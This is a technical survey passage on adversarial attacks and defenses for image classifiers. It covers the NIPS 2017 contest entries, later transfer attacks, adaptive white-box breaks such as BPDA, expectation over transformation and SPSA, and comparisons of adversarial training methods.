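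Even that benefit could have come mostly from better accuracy on clean images rather than from resistance to attacks. In this test, four non-local blocks raised the all-or-nothing score by 3.3 percentage points, from 43.1% to 46.4%, but they also raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, from 62.3% to 65.3%. The score under attack rose only from 69% to 71% of clean accuracy.

### Newer transfer attacks on the 2017 defenses

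Li and colleagues kept close to the 2017 rules, using 5,000 images and drawing the perturbation budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They attacked the three best defenses with TSAIL's winning attack, then strengthened it with "ghost networks", which are slightly altered copies of the surrogates. The table gives the success rates of both versions. The public network was one of the surrogates, so the attacker had its exact weights.

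| Target | TSAIL's 2017 attack | With ghost networks |
|---|---|---|
| Public Inception ResNet v2 | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| TSAIL's defense | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| iyswim's defense | 43.2% | 52.3% |
| Anil Thomas's defense | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Under the original attack, the three defenses finish in their contest order, but TSAIL's lead is much larger. When the attack uses ghost networks, the second- and third-place defenses swap places, with less than one percentage point between them. Ghost networks strengthen the attack by eight or nine percentage points against those two defenses but by only 1.2 against TSAIL's. Both attacks are versions of the method that TSAIL's own members had developed, and the denoisers had trained on similar attacks, so these results are limited evidence that TSAIL deserved first place.

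*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) gave the opposite impression with a different attack, which looked for changes that would still work if the image moved by a few pixels. Three of the four researchers had belonged to TSAIL in 2017, so they were attacking their own winning defense. The team used the contest's 1,000 development images, a fixed budget of 16 and four ordinarily trained surrogates. The table gives the success rates.

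| Attack | Public Inception ResNet v2 | TSAIL's defense | iyswim's defense | Anil Thomas's defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| Momentum | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Random resizing | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Random resizing, translation-invariant | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |

The three defenses finish in their contest order against FGSM, but they are within 1.7 percentage points of one another against the strongest attack. With 1,000 images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The attacker needed neither knowledge of the defenses nor an adversarially trained network.

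More surprisingly, the defenses did no better than the public network that all three contained, except for TSAIL's under FGSM. In the contest, that network had averaged 77.3%, and each of the three defenses had averaged more than 91%. The choice of surrogates probably explains the difference. Most leading attackers in 2017 had computed their changes on the public network, and processing the image first disrupted those changes. In the test by Li and colleagues, which also used that network as a surrogate, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of images without processing and on 43.2% with iyswim's. When Dong and colleagues left the network out of their surrogates, the processing no longer helped. Much of the leading defenses' advantage in the contest therefore came from disrupting attacks computed on a well-known public network.

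In practice, a translation-invariant attack smooths the gradient over neighboring pixels. toshi_k did much the same in 2017 to improve transfer, according to the code page *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*. The contest thus already included an attack that exploited this weakness, but averaging over 145 attacks gave it too little weight to affect the result. In the later test by Xie and colleagues, it was one of the two attacks that did the most damage to TSAIL's defense.

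The momentum attack's success rate against TSAIL's defense also rose with the budget, from 13.6% with the contest's mixture of budgets to 38.6% with a budget of 16 and 69.9% with a budget of 32 in the tests that Sharma and colleagues ran for CAAD 2018. The surrogates also differed, so the budget does not explain the whole increase.

### Results from 2026

Researchers still use TSAIL's denoiser as a test case. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16. For most of the attacks, the only surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives the success rates of four attacks. DeCoWA warps the image during the attack, and OPS combines many transformations with random changes.

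| Target | Iterative FGSM | Momentum | DeCoWA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 17.7% | 37.4% | 94.2% | 98.7% |
| TSAIL's denoiser | 5.9% | 17.9% | 90.1% | 98.1% |
| Diffusion-based purification | 8.7% | 13.3% | 41.3% | 88.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 43.1% | 69.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 60.9% |

The denoiser looks like the best defense against iterative FGSM and the worst against OPS, which fooled it almost as often as it fooled an undefended Inception v3. The adversarially trained network ranks last against iterative FGSM and first against OPS. These rates include images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. Such images probably account for most of the adversarially trained network's 39.7% under iterative FGSM, because that attack transfers poorly. Between the weakest attack and the strongest,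 that network's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 39.1%, while the denoiser's fell from 94.1% to 1.9%.

Randomized smoothing came second against OPS. Like Moraes's entry, it adds random noise to the image before classifying it, but it combines the predictions for many noisy copies. This result is consistent with the high worst-case score of Moraes's defense, although the two methods differ too much for one to test the other.

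The adversarially trained network also faced an easier test than it might have, because the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. Awad and colleagues had much more success attacking such networks when they used adversarially trained surrogates. The 2026 results show that adversarial training held up better than denoising against the same attacks, but they don't show that it would stop a well-prepared attacker.

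Results from separate papers are hard to compare, so a single benchmark is useful here. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and the development images from NIPS 2017. Its momentum attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 53.0% of images, compared with 37.4% in Wang and colleagues' test, but the two groups used different image sizes and step sizes. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons.

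Even so, attacks have improved. The strongest version of the attack by Liang and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on 98.5% of images. It also fooled ConViT, a newer network with a very different design, on 58.5%, compared with 13.7% for the momentum attack.

Researchers still widely use the contest's material. *IDATA* (2026) calls the set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images a standard benchmark for transfer and includes the public ensemble-trained networks among its targets. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses its own sample of ImageNet photographs but still tests against TSAIL's denoiser. Researchers can therefore follow one defense over nine years, but they have also had that long to tune their attacks to the same images, so success rates on other photographs could be somewhat lower.

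### Later contests with more access

Attackers in later contests had more information about their targets. The Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed up to 1,000 queries per image, according to AIcrowd. In 2021, the TSAIL group and Alibaba's security group held a contest alongside a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, in which participants wrote white-box attacks on defense models. Attackers no longer had to guess which networks a defender had used, so an unusual design offered much less protection. The aim was to find each model's worst-case accuracy, which the 2017 organizers had calculated only after announcing the winners.

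## Adaptive attacks on the defenses that altered their input

Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest did not know how rival defenses worked. Within months of the contest, researchers with full knowledge of the methods behind the two best defenses attacked both methods and reduced accuracy to 1% or less each time.

### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

TSAIL's guided denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random or non-differentiable steps. The denoiser *D* and the classifier *f* therefore form one larger network, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

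$$\nabla_x J\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\mathsf T} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x)$$

The last factor measures how the loss responds to each pixel value of the denoised image. The matrix in front measures how each denoised value responds to the original pixel values. An attacker needs the matrix to find changes that still raise the loss after denoising. Leaving it out gives changes that would raise the loss of the classifier alone, which are the kind the denoiser learned to counter. TSAIL's training already sent gradients back through the classifier to adjust the denoiser's weights, so the attack only has to extend them to the original pixels.

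Liao and colleagues did not run this test. The attacks they called white-box used gradients from classifiers without the denoiser. At a budget of 4, one of their guided denoisers kept Inception v3 at 75.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% on clean images. They concede in a footnote that these attacks should be called "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know about the defense.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard PGD through the published denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of 4, the smallest in the contest. Accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks produced the chosen label on 100% of images. Sharma and colleagues' targeted momentum attack, which did not use the denoiser's gradient, had failed completely against TSAIL's defense.

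Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already broken the denoiser at a budget of only 2. Accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack from the undefended classifier and 0% under an attack on the whole model. They used PGD, which was enough without the gradient-free attack their paper also presents. They point out that a 2014 study of denoising networks on MNIST had found the same problem. The combined model in that study was more vulnerable to an informed attacker than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite the 2014 study as the first to propose such a defense.

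Athalye and Carlini do not say whether they attacked one denoiser-classifier pair or all four in the contest entry. The same method would also work on all four, because averaging their logits is differentiable, but each step would take roughly four times as much computation.

### Averaging over random draws

Random resizing and padding is a different problem for an attacker. Each random pattern has a usable gradient, but the attacker cannot know which pattern the defense will draw. The solution is to look for a change that works on average over all patterns, a method called expectation over transformation:

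$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(f(t(x')),y)\big], \qquad \nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(f(t(x')),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{x'} J\big(f(t_i(x')),y\big)$$

Here *t* is one random transformation and *T* is the distribution from which the defense draws it. In each step, the attacker draws *k* transformations, computes the gradient through each one and updates the image using the average gradient.

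This invented example has three pixel values and five draws. The first three columns of numbers are gradients. The last two give the approximate change in the loss when each pixel value moves by 1 in the direction of the first draw's gradient or the average gradient.

| Draw | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Following draw 1 | Following the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +1 | −4 | +11 | −9 |
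| 2 | −3 | +3 | +2 | −2 | +8 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | −5 | +9 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| 5 | −2 | +5 | +3 | 0 | +10 |
| Average | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +4 |

An attacker who uses only the first draw raises pixels 1 and 2 and lowers pixel 3. This greatly increases the loss for that draw but does not increase it for any other. An attacker who follows the average over all five draws lowers pixel 1 and raises pixels 2 and 3, which increases the loss for four of the five. The attacker makes new draws at the next step, so the change does not overfit to these five.

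The number of possible patterns hardly matters, just as an opinion poll does not need a larger sample in a larger country. The random error of an average over *k* draws shrinks with the square root of *k*, so with 30 draws it is less than a fifth of the error from one draw, whether the defense has 12,528 patterns or a million. Errors in separate steps also partly cancel.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to fool classifiers with physical objects seen from many angles. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and applied random rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness to each. On average, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of these random versions. Fooling the classifier across a wider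 range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

Their paper appeared in July 2017, before the contest's final deadline. Sangxia Huang's contest attack also averaged gradients over a few random transformations, so the idea was available to contestants. But no attacker knew that the second-place defense used random resizing.

### Random resizing and padding against informed attackers

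Xie and colleagues tested informed attackers with 21 fixed patterns. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0.6% on those patterns but worked much less well on new random ones, because it had fitted the patterns it was given. Single-step FGSM at a budget of 10 did more damage on new patterns, reducing accuracy to 32.8%.

That FGSM result resembles one of several signs of gradient masking listed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which is that single-step attacks beat iterative ones. The comparison is not exact, because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small L2 change while FGSM uses its whole budget. Even so, the result was a reason to try a stronger iterative attack.

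Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defense of Xie and colleagues using expectation over transformation, at a budget of 8. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. The attacker knew how the defense chose its patterns but not which ones it would draw. Uesato and colleagues used the same approach at a budget of 2. Accuracy was 36% when they optimized the attack against 21 fixed patterns and about 1% when they drew new patterns at each step.

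The team behind the defense dismissed an attack on all the patterns as computationally impossible and wrote, in its part of the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, that informed attackers "still cannot break this defense completely in practice". The report appeared in April 2018, about two months after the successful attack, though the team may have written its part earlier. The team wrongly assumed that an attacker had to defeat every pattern at once, when a modest random sample of patterns in each step was enough.

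The 0.0% result is for Inception v3 with ordinary training, whereas the contest entry used the public ensemble-trained network and averaged 30 predictions. Uesato and colleagues also tested defensive methods separately from adversarial training. The published attacks therefore broke the method but did not test the exact entry that came second.

The full entry would probably have failed against an adaptive attack too. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the public network without random resizing was 0.9% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it offered little protection against an informed iterative attack. Averaging 30 predictions would not help much, because the result is close to the average over all patterns, which is the target of expectation over transformation.

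### Median filters and other preprocessing

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose median filter came fourth, tested it only against attacks computed without the filter, which he acknowledged was "not exactly a white-box attack". The filter looked especially good against small changes, cutting the error rate of his adversarially trained ensemble from 91.9% to 10.6% at a budget of 2. These figures, like those from the first tests of the guided denoiser, measure how well the defense disrupts changes computed without it.

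Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested his entry, but they broke similar defenses in two ways. One is for preprocessing that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. If the preprocessing *g* changes an image only slightly, the attacker runs it normally to get the output but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

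In a simple case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the preprocessing rounds pixel values to multiples of 8. Values of 101 and 102 both become 104, so the true gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. The attacker instead computes the classifier's gradient at 104 and applies it to the original value. The direction is only approximately right, but its errors tend to even out over many steps.

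Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA and expectation over transformation to attack five kinds of preprocessing that other researchers had proposed, including JPEG compression, cropping with rescaling, and storing pixel values with fewer bits. The strongest defense had been over 60% accurate in the original tests, but accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest L2 budget those tests had included. Athalye and Carlini also used BPDA to attack Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image, and accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4.

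The other way is the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues, called SPSA. It picks a random pattern *v* of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and compares the loss after small changes in both directions:

$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

SPSA approximates the gradient by averaging estimates over many random patterns, using only the model's outputs. A classifier defended with JPEG compression had 15% accuracy under a transfer attack at a budget of 2, and SPSA reduced this to 0%.

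A median filter should be easier to attack than JPEG compression. Each median depends on the middle values in its window, so the gradient can pass to those pixels. An attacker could also use BPDA, which works best when preprocessing changes the image little. Sharma and colleagues' two-bit defense from CAAD 2018 differs more from the tested examples because it can change a pixel value by as much as 63. SPSA would not depend on BPDA's approximation.

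### Whether randomness can help

An attacker can submit the same image to a randomized defense repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. This does not work against a fixed defense, which gives the same answer every time. If a randomized defense labels an attacked image correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, it is right in all *N* attempts with probability *p*ᴺ. For *p* = 0.9, this is 35% after ten attempts and 4% after 30. Defenses in NIPS 2017 classified each attacked image once, so this weakness could not affect the ranking.

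In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether randomness made three newer defenses robust. They made each defense deterministic by using the same random numbers for every image. For randomized smoothing, the random and deterministic versions were equally accurate under PGD once they used about five noisy copies of each image. The benefit came from combining the predictions for those copies, which does not require new noise for each image.

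Their result for DiffPure is less clear. This defense adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 83% when the defense alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with only one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point gap between new noise and a single fixed pattern could be a benefit of randomness. But an informed attacker should easily average over two alternating patterns, so the gap may instead reflect a weakness in the attack.

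Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness can help against attackers who can only query the model. These attackers can also average out the randomness, but this takes more queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that averaged several queries per step succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defense that added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's own defense, which randomly rescales the model's output scores, resisted the attack better.

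Other recent papers mostly accept that randomness alone will not stop an informed attacker. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) acknowledges that attacks of this kind easily break most random defenses. *DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression and BaRT, which combines many random transformations, using attacks that included both BPDA and averaging. At a budget of 4, both defenses were less than 10% accurate on two of the networks tested. The paper's new defense, built from filters, was over 50% accurate on the same networks. The defense's designers reported this result themselves, as the designers of random resizing did with their first results.

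*MOAT* (2026) revives random resizing with a more modest claim. It uses the method to protect vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, from images designed to make them do extra computation. The paper expects an informed attacker to need expectation over transformation and presents the attacker's added computation as the benefit. With 30 draws per step, an attack takes about 30 times as much computation. This could matter to someone attacking millions of images but does little to protect any single image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

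According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), randomized smoothing has a mathematical guarantee against L2 changes, which most random defenses lack. The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows. Adding more noise gives better protection but makes clean images harder to classify. Rafael Moraes's noise defense in NIPS 2017, which probably made only one prediction per image, had no such guarantee.

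### Which attacker makes a fair test

Supporters of the 2017 entries can reply that the teams built them for attackers without access to the model, and that the entries did well against such attackers. Liao and colleagues argued that defenses against transfer attacks were more desirable because white-box attacks were less likely in practice. Uesato and colleagues partly agreed. They credited the guided denoiser, random resizing and ensemble adversarial training with significant progress against oblivious attackers, and the contest with encouraging that progress.

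This reply holds for the contest entries but not for the papers about them, which claimed more. Liao and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the denoiser made a classifier more robust to both white-box and transfer attacks. Xie and colleagues made the same claim for random resizing, especially against iterative attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested random resizing against the kind of attacker that Xie and colleagues said it could resist.

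Athalye and Carlini also reject the weaker standard, writing that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful" because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. They think even an attacker without access to the model may know which kind of defense it uses and lack only the exact weights. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would also let the attacker query the model. By either group's standard, the NIPS 2017 contest gave attackers too little information.

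Secrecy was also temporary, and Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser using its released code and trained models. Knowing the type of defense can help an attacker even without its weights. Attackers soon adopted random resizing and padding themselves, and Wang and colleagues list it as an established way to strengthen transfer attacks.

Still, white-box results can exaggerate the danger from an attacker who knows less about the defense. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports attacks computed only on an ordinary Inception v3. An attack that used random resizing fooled the guided denoiser on 6.9% of images and the random-resizing defense on 8.0%. A translation-invariant attack fooled them on 16.9% and 12.0%, respectively. Both defenses therefore still stop many simple transfer attacks, even though researchers had reduced their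 white-box accuracy to almost nothing years earlier.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the contest that practical applications might achieve "reasonable" robustness against attackers without access to the model. The white-box breaks do not refute this, because they assume an attacker who has that access. The later transfer attacks are better evidence against it, because they fooled the denoiser on most images without using its gradient. The denoiser's high contest score therefore depended on the methods attackers used in 2017 as well as on what they were allowed to know.

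## White-box tests of the adversarially trained winners

Adversarial training held up better than denoising or random resizing against attackers with full access to the network, but two early versions for ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing, fell to about 1% accuracy or less. The CAAD 2018 winner kept about 40%, although against a kind of attack that is easier to resist. Many of the tests used related networks instead of the submitted ones, so their results may not apply to the contest entries.

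### Ensemble adversarial training

The public Inception ResNet v2 won the first development round of NIPS 2017 by more than five points. It was 97.9% accurate on the clean contest images, and that round's attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for the method. They showed that if a network resists the fixed attacks used in its training, its error under a future attack is bounded, provided that the new attack is not "much stronger" on average than the old ones. Attackers soon found much stronger ones, and in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues list attacks that use momentum, altered copies of the image, or the gradients that pass through a network's skip connections. The skip-connection attack reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at a budget of 16, whereas the strongest transfer attack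 in their original tests had left it at 73.0%. They maintain that the method still helps against the newer attacks, but they changed "strong robustness" in the abstract to "stronger robustness".

They had never claimed that the method would stop a white-box iterative attack. The public network was 74.0% accurate under a single-step white-box attack, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks with more steps. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) compared several kinds of training on ImageNet using attacks of up to ten steps at a budget of 16. Each attack targeted a random wrong class or the least likely one. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

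| Training | White-box attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | not listed |
| Single-step adversarial training | 1.5% | not listed |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 47.1% |
| PGD adversarial training, half the images clean | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 46.7% |

Ensemble adversarial training had the best result against transfer attacks but almost the worst against white-box attacks, where it scored only 0.6 points above an undefended network. These figures appear to be for the Inception v3 version, not the larger network from the contest, but Tramèr and colleagues report the same weakness in both.

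Part of the problem was training on single steps. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how badly the gradient at an image predicts the loss nearby:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|J(x+\delta) - J(x) - \delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla_x J(x)\big|$$

If the loss changes linearly in every direction, γ is zero and one gradient is all an attacker needs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Training on weak attacks had made the loss surface curved, and attackers could overcome the curvature by taking more steps.

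The public network remained vulnerable to white-box attacks, but its general approach of training on attacks that need little computation proved more useful than that network's results indicated. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a single-step attack with a random start, it was over 90% accurate against that attack but 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. Their 2020 note describes a later result that they call surprising, in which a similar single-step method with better step sizes and early stopping came close to multi-step training in white-box tests.

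### Adversarial logit pairing

The 27.9% result for logit pairing briefly looked like a breakthrough. The organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge had used the method to train their ResNet-50 baseline.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a released ImageNet model four months after the paper proposing that defense appeared. They first used the inventors' evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At a perturbation budget of 16, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the attacker's randomly chosen label to 98.6% of images. A non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss surface around many images was bumpy, so the attack took longer to succeed than on an undefended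 network, but it succeeded about as often.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore broke a model trained with logit pairing but did not test the models behind the published figure.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the method more broadly by attacking several models they had trained themselves and a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. All attacks had a budget of 16 and random targets. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the attack failed from all 100 random starts.

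| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training, half the images clean | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, no clean images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
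| The same with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model ranks first under the ten-step attack but below every adversarially trained model under the strongest attack. Ranking these defenses by the usual ten-step attack would therefore have produced the wrong winner, even with full white-box access.

The released models also differed from the method that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended, which was to add the pairing penalty to adversarial training. They were trained to classify only clean images, and adversarial images entered training only through the penalty. When half of the training images were clean, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. Without clean images, the gain was 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the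 gains reflected real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

The contest's ResNet-50 baseline was probably the released Tiny ImageNet model or a close relative, since Alexey Kurakin, one of the organizers, helped develop logit pairing. Two leading teams used that baseline as a surrogate, so a network that is easy to attack can still be useful for making attacks.

### Feature denoising

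Xie and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with PGD at a budget of 16, again with random targets. Their denoising blocks are differentiable, so the attack's gradients passed through the whole defense, which avoided the mistake in the first tests of TSAIL's denoiser. The team also tried FGSM, iterative FGSM and the momentum attack, and found that PGD was the strongest.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
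|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 52.5% | not listed | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| CAAD 2018 entry | not listed | 56.0% | 40.4% | not listed |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the network with four denoising blocks lost 10.2 points of accuracy between 10 and 100 attack steps, but only 2.9 more between 100 and 2,000. More steps alone would probably not have broken this network, although they were enough to break the released logit-pairing model. But Xie and colleagues did not report results for many random starts, which lowered the accuracy of the purely adversarially trained network in Mosbach and colleagues' test by another 3.2 points.

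Against a 10-step attack, the contest entry was slightly more accurate than the ResNet-152 with four blocks, but against a 100-step attack it was 5.1 points less accurate. Its accuracy after 100 steps was lower than the other network's after 2,000. By this measure, the team had built a more robust network than the one it entered.

Denoising itself added about three points at both ends of the range. As in the transfer tests, much of that gain probably came from higher clean accuracy. When the team trained the same designs only on clean images, the denoising blocks made no significant difference to clean accuracy, so they seem to improve adversarial training rather than image classification in general.

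Adversarial training accounted for most of the robustness, and the details of the training mattered a lot. Kannan and colleagues had reached only 3.9% accuracy under attack with PGD training, while Xie and colleagues reached 49.7% under a ten-step attack with a plain ResNet-101. The two teams used different networks, batch sizes and shares of clean images, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most. Adversarial training, which had looked nearly useless on ImageNet in March 2018, was the best method available by the end of the year.

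A little independent evidence supports feature denoising on smaller images. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three published methods and attacked each version with white-box PGD at a budget of about 8. Feature denoising kept 45.2% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for TRADES and 42.7% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

### Random targets and non-targeted attacks

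The ImageNet results for feature denoising depend on the attacker having to aim at a randomly chosen class. Let *z*ᵢ be the network's score for class *i*, and *y* the true class. An attack aimed at class *r* tries to raise *z*ᵣ above *z*ᵧ. A non-targeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so with a perfect search it always does at least as well:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\big[z_r(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\delta}\,\max_{i\neq y}\,\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

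Suppose a network gives a photograph of a terrier a score of 12 for the correct breed, 10 for a similar breed, 5 for a cat and −3 for a truck. If the budget lets an attacker close a gap of up to 6 points, the similar breed is within reach but the cat and the truck are not. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so if five are within reach, a random target will be one of them only about once in 200 attempts. An attack that pushes the image toward "truck" may still cause an error by accident, because the change can make the network output the wrong breed. Xie and colleagues counted such errors against the defense, which makes their test somewhat harder than one that counts only the target label.

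Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended them for ImageNet, where confusing two similar breeds of dog is not a very meaningful failure. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice suits someone presenting an attack, because forcing a particular label is harder than causing any error. For the same reason, they argued, resisting random targets is a weaker claim for a defense than resisting any error. NIPS 2017 and CAAD 2018 counted every wrong label as an error and included non-targeted attacks. In the later white-box tests, attackers had more information than in the contests but the harder goal of forcing a particular label.

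Qin and colleagues ran non-targeted white-box attacks on ImageNet networks. Their defense adds the quantity γ to the training loss so that the network learns a loss surface without sharp bends. A ResNet-152 trained this way kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 4 on the first 1,000 test images. They reported this as a record, ahead of their own re-creations of PGD training and feature denoising. Feature denoising therefore scored below 47% at a quarter of the budget that Xie and colleagues had allowed. Xie and colleagues' network had kept 42.6% accuracy against random targets at the full budget of 16, even after 2,000 steps. The networks and attack settings differ, but the results suggest that a non-targeted attacker can do similar damage with a much smaller change.

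### The winners of the Adversarial Vision Challenge

Brendel and colleagues ran their white-box test on the actual submissions. The three winning defenses had clearly beaten the organizers' baselines against the contest's own attacks, but that improvement carried over only "to a small extent" to four gradient-based attacks with full access to the models.

This is more direct evidence about contest entries than most of the later research provides, and it came from the organizers, not the teams, but it is hard to interpret. The logit-pairing baseline was a low standard if it resembled the model that Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 3.6%. But logit pairing can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss a model's weaknesses. If the four attacks failed to find the baseline's nearest adversarial examples, the baseline looked more robust than it was, and the winners' advantage looked smaller than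 it was.

In the same test, the five winning non-targeted attacks came much closer in strength to the white-box attacks than the organizers' baseline attacks did. Contest scores against the winning attacks were therefore a better guide to white-box robustness than scores against the baselines, although attackers with access to a model's gradients still had an advantage.

### TRADES and DDN training

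TRADES, the method behind the winning defense, gained little over standard adversarial training in a separate test on the contest's own dataset. Xiao and Zheng, who used both methods as baselines for their own defense, trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and attacked it with white-box PGD at a budget of about 8. They report 17.7% accuracy under attack for TRADES and 17.3% for standard adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, with clean accuracies of 40.6% and 42.7%. The test set they describe has 10,000 images, so the 0.4-point gap under attack could easily be due to chance. Petuum-CMU's winning entry combined three networks, used more training data and competed on L2 distance, so these results don't measure how robust the entry itself was.

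TRADES compares better with other training methods when the attack is stronger. Qin and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with different methods and tested each version against three attacks, at a budget of 8. The weak attack takes 20 gradient steps. The strong one is a better-tuned non-targeted attack. The very strong one runs a separate attack toward each of the nine wrong classes and succeeds if any of them does.

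| Training | Clean | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 85.6% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 86.3% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

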